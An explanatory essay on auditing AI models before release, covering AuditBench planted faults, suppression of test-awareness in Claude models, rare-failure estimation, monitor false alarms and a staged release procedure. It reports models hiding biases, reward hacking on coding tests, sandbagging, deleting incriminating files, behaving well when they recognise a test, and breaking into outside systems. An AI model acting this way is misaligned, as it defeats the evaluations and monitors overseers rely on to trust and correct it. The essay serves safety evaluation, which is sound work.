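This trend weakens behavioural evidence, because written reasoning is one of a model's outputs. Internal evidence becomes more necessary as a result, but no more accurate. Anthropic already runs production monitors that rely on translating activations into text, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

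## How can experiments and interpretability be combined?

An interpretability tool can help a company choose better tests even if the tool isn't reliable enough to base a decision about releasing a model on, because a false lead usually wastes only some of the testers' time.

### Choosing what to test

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of models in which researchers planted faults. One model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and not to admit this when asked. An AI agent had to identify the fault. It succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which sparse-autoencoder features were active inside the model. Some of these features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

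The agent formed a suspicion from the features and confirmed it with the model's answers. Sparse autoencoders suit this kind of work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that they were good for finding unexpected explanations, but that simpler tools such as probes did better when researchers already knew which concept to detect.

Anthropic uses interpretability tools in this practical way. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with sparse-autoencoder features and with models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With Claude Opus 4.5, researchers started instead from behavioural tests that had found isolated cases of the model deceiving by omission, and then monitored the model's features to learn more.

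Testers can also get leads by exaggerating what has changed since the previous model. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate word a score, and researchers can combine the scores of the new and old models:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If the old model gives a word a score of 2 and the new one gives it 3, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 4. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, in this way. The amplified model pointed out more often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its response. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong. Testers then have to check whether the real model has the same tendencies in a milder form.

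This approach fails when nobody turns the clue into the right test. Another AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known test cases. One of its active features was for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the fault.

### Making a model less suspicious of tests

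Even the right test can't confirm a suspicion if the model recognises it and behaves well for that reason. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 scenarios that tempted it to, for example by deleting evidence against itself, but over 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. To try to get round this problem, Anthropic subtracted a test-related vector, and misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which evaluated the model independently, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

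Anthropic's researchers suppressed 14 such directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They computed the other four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

| Test | Mentions of a test, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Misaligned actions with suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
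|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the tempting scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. When the researchers suppressed ten random features instead, mentions fell by less and the model never took a misaligned action. Disturbing the network in general therefore probably didn't cause the extra misbehaviour, though it may have caused some of the effect in the sycophancy experiments.

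The 8–9% figure is uncertain. It is the worst result from 14 directions, most of which gave between 0% and 5%, so chance may have exaggerated it, as with the winner's curse in A/B tests. Even if only one direction had been tested, 8 failures in 100 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate between about 3.5% and 15%. The comparison with Sonnet 4's 11% therefore shows little. The sabotage scenarios are better evidence that the newer model had improved, because the gap there is far too large to be due to chance.

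A suppressed direction may also represent more than awareness of tests. If it represented something about ethics too, suppressing it would make the model behave worse for a reason unrelated to its awareness of tests. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. In one scenario the altered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually comes before such an action, so the intervention may have partly damaged its ability to reason. Recognising a test may also simply have reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles, so the result doesn't imply that it was plotting to deceive its testers.

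Anthropic has repeated the experiment with later models. Suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It made Claude Mythos Preview more willing to help people misuse it but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's results. Suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far.

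If misbehaviour rises well above what random directions produce, a company has good reason to doubt the original score. A result like the one for financial crimes, where misbehaviour stayed at zero, is harder to interpret. The model might behave equally well in real use, or the suppression might have left enough unspoken awareness to keep it from misbehaving.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

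Suppressing a model's awareness of tests doesn't help with a failure too rare to appear in them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied whether a model's activations can be used to estimate the probability of such a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways of doing this on small language models with one, two or four layers.

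They defined the rare event as the model choosing one particular word or word fragment next when given random text. They ran the models a very large number of times to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs, and ordinary sampling would usually not produce the event in that many runs.

Wu and Hilton used one method, importance sampling, to search for rare inputs. Their program looks for texts that make the target word likely, then corrects for the bias this search introduces. It fails if it can't find any such text. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to study rare answers to a given question.

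The other method, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find one. Suppose a model outputs a dangerous word whenever the sum of two internal quantities, a and b, exceeds 10. In 1,000 test texts the sum never exceeds 8, so sampling alone shows only that the model probably outputs the word for fewer than 3 in 1,000 texts. But a reaches 6 in one text and b reaches 5 in another, which would add up to 11. The method combines every observed a with every observed b, giving a million pairs. If 4 of these pairs sum to more than 10, it estimates the probability of the dangerous word as 4 in a million.

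Wu and Hilton's best version splits the activations just before the model's final step into a part along a direction that favours the target word and a part containing everything else. Importance sampling was more accurate than this method in their experiments, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

ARC still thinks extrapolation is worth pursuing because some triggers are practically impossible to find. Its example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that finding an input that produces a given output would take impractically long. However, anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. If a chatbot gave dangerous help only when a message contained a secret ten-digit code, that trigger would be similarly hard to find.

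Extrapolation's weakness is that it assumes the two parts, a and b, are independent. If a safeguard in the model makes b small whenever a is large, the dangerous combinations never occur and the estimate is too high. If the same texts raise both a and b, the estimate is too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the method mostly overestimates rare events.

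They propose reaching the rare event in stages instead. A one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, and a program can estimate each step from a manageable number of simulated activations. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method worked better than extrapolation in the one- and four-layer models and about as well in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, which a company worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer.

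ARC's larger aim is to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without running it. *Competing with sampling*, an ARC post, illustrates why this could be valuable with an example, summarised by 4o4-ai, in which a catastrophe requires three conditions that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Observing all three at once would take about 10¹⁸ trials. If researchers understood the model well enough to know that the conditions were independent, they could measure each with about 3 million trials and multiply the results. Aircraft engineers couldn't safely multiply the failure rates of separately written programs because they didn't know whether the programs failed independently.

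In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this aim for simple networks with random weights. Their method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from one layer to the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method could sometimes estimate a probability a hundred times too small for sampling to measure, with an error of under 30%.

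However, these networks were untrained, and training creates specific patterns that the method doesn't track. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a network with 432 adjustable numbers, trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling. The largest AlgZoo network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 adjustable numbers.

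A company releasing a chatbot with billions of weights can't use this approach yet. For now, the most practical combination is Angell and colleagues' method of sampling from an unsafe copy of the model. They suggest extending it to long conversations by adding a simulated user, but have not tried this.

### Monitoring a staged rollout

During a staged rollout, a company can run a probe on every answer and treat a score above some level as an alarm. If the probe is fast enough, the company can block a flagged answer before the user sees it.

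If the harm is rare, almost all alarms will be false. Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of harmful conversations but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a billion conversations, it catches 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct.

The company could require a second monitor of the same quality to agree before acting on an alarm. If the monitors' errors are independent, both will flag only one in a million harmless conversations. About half of the remaining alarms will then be right, and the monitors will still catch 98% of harmful conversations. The table shows how much these results depend on that independence.

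| Monitors, per billion conversations | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, with independent errors | 980 | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Two, when the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 980 | 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two, with identical errors | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

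One reason to pair a probe with a monitor that reads only the text is that they are less likely to make the same mistakes than two probes are. But both could still wrongly flag, for example, a novelist's question about a poisoning.

Harmless conversations are plentiful, so before the rollout a company can measure how often false alarms coincide. Showing that a monitor catches 99% of real harms is much harder, because there are so few to test it on. The company has to write or plant examples.

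A probe also needs a direction that predicts misbehaviour, and the directions in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment predicted it poorly. The researchers tested whether the activity of the awareness features distinguished misaligned responses from good ones, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. The activity distinguished them only weakly, although suppressing such features had increased misbehaviour.

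The company should decide before the rollout how many alarms will make it withdraw the model. Suppose the first stage covers 10 million conversations and the two monitors have independent errors. If one conversation in a million is still harmful, the company should expect about 20 alarms, half of them false. If the new model has tripled the rate of harm, it should expect about 39. If the company withdraws the model at 30 alarms, it would withdraw an unchanged model about 2% of the time and the more harmful one about 95% of the time. There would also be few enough alarms for people to read them all, so the company could base its rule on confirmed cases instead.

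If the harm can't be undone, waiting for 30 alarms would be reckless. The company should stop the rollout after a single confirmed case, though even that may be too late.

### Planting faults to test the auditors

An audit that finds no faults is weak evidence that a model has none unless the company knows how often its auditors find real faults. The company can measure this by planting faults in copies of a model and asking people who don't know what the faults are to look for them. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise of this kind at Anthropic, in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its answers were scored.

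AuditBench makes such exercises repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattery, loyalty to a foreign government or inventing citations. The researchers planted each fault in four ways, training models on either conversations that showed the fault or documents that described it, and using either a weaker or a stronger method to teach them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

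With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and none needed access to the model's internals. They used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. Some prompts made the model being studied continue raw text, some supplied the first words of its answer, and others had it write the user's side of the conversation.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the agent discovered this by having the model write the user's side of conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent checked how it treated people from other companies. With this tool, the agent found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against confessing. None of the tools that examine a model's internals helped.

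Internal tools helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points among the document-trained models given the stronger training. Steering models towards honesty had the lowest success rate of any tool, 22.3% overall, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

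Access to internals could still be useful despite these results. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better auditor might have used the same clues more effectively. The planted faults also appear in a model's behaviour once somebody asks the right question, which favours behavioural tools. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would be harder to catch with those tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

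The detection rate determines how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its new model hides bad behaviour from tests. If the model can tell that it is being tested, a pass leaves that chance at 1%, because the model would pass whether or not it was hiding bad behaviour.

Now suppose the company has an internal check that flags 70% of models with hidden bad behaviour and 5% of good ones. Of 10,000 models like this one, 100 would be hiding something and 9,900 would not. The check would clear 30 of the bad models and 9,405 of the good ones. If it clears the company's model, the chance that the model is hiding something is

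30 / (30 + 9,405) ≈ 0.3%

If the check flags the model, the chance rises to about 12%. The flag is still probably a false alarm, but 12% is too high to ignore, so the company needs to investigate further.

In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. With a detection rate of 22% instead of 70%, a clear result would lower the chance of a fault only from 1% to about 0.8%. Nobody knows which group a model with a naturally occurring fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that are relatively easy to read. Auditors should also examine models without planted faults, so that the company can measure the rate of false alarms.

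### A release procedure

The table shows the evidence needed for each of the four claims a company might make about a new model. The procedure combines the methods and findings discussed so far. It is not an existing standard of any company or regulator.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is better on average for present users | An A/B test judged by a metric kept out of training, repeated with new users | The gain disappears, or a measure of harm may have worsened by more than an agreed margin |
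| A known failure is no more common than a stated rate | Expert checks of real conversations, and monitors tested on planted failures | The upper bound on the failure rate is above the limit |
| No catastrophe will occur over the model's lifetime | Barriers outside the model that prevent any single failure from becoming a catastrophe | Some irreversible harm depends only on the model's good behaviour |
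| The model will behave well in untried situations | Audits with a measured detection rate, tests rerun with awareness suppressed, and a gradual extension of the model's powers | Suppression reveals misbehaviour, an internal warning remains unexplained, or the company couldn't take the new power back |

The company should write down its claims and limits before it sees any results. It should then run the offline tests and internal audits while no user can be harmed, and start the A/B test only if the model passes. As with Verification Coverage, strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another, so a model's popularity with users wouldn't justify letting it control a power station.

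For a known type of failure, testers can plant examples to estimate what share a monitor catches, then correct its count for those it misses. Suppose the company claims that its chatbot misstates the maximum safe dose in at most one in 10,000 conversations about medicines. In a million of these conversations, the monitor flags errors and pharmacists confirm 40 of them. If the monitor caught 80% of planted errors, the true number is probably about 50, half the 100 that the claim allows. The pharmacists should also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, in case real errors are harder to detect than planted ones. If the monitor caught only a tenth of real errors, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 11 that it had missed.

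No test before release can establish the lifetime claim, so the company should instead make the narrower claim that the model can't cause a catastrophe unless a separate safeguard also fails. Engineers don't need to understand the model to examine a safeguard such as human approval of irreversible actions. When the danger is information the model could give out, the safeguard has to be a filter on its answers. Such a filter will miss some dangerous answers, and a low estimated miss rate doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

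How much power a model gets should depend on the evidence about how it would behave in situations where it hasn't been tested. A firm that wants a model to run its computer network should complete the audits and suppression tests before giving it control of even one server. If a later step would leave the firm unable to take back control, neither the model's record on smaller tasks nor a reassuring result from today's interpretability tools would be enough to justify that step.

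A company also has to revise its conclusions after release. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Under this procedure, the company would re-examine the claims that such an incident contradicted, and withdraw any powers it had given the model based on those claims until new evidence supported restoring them.
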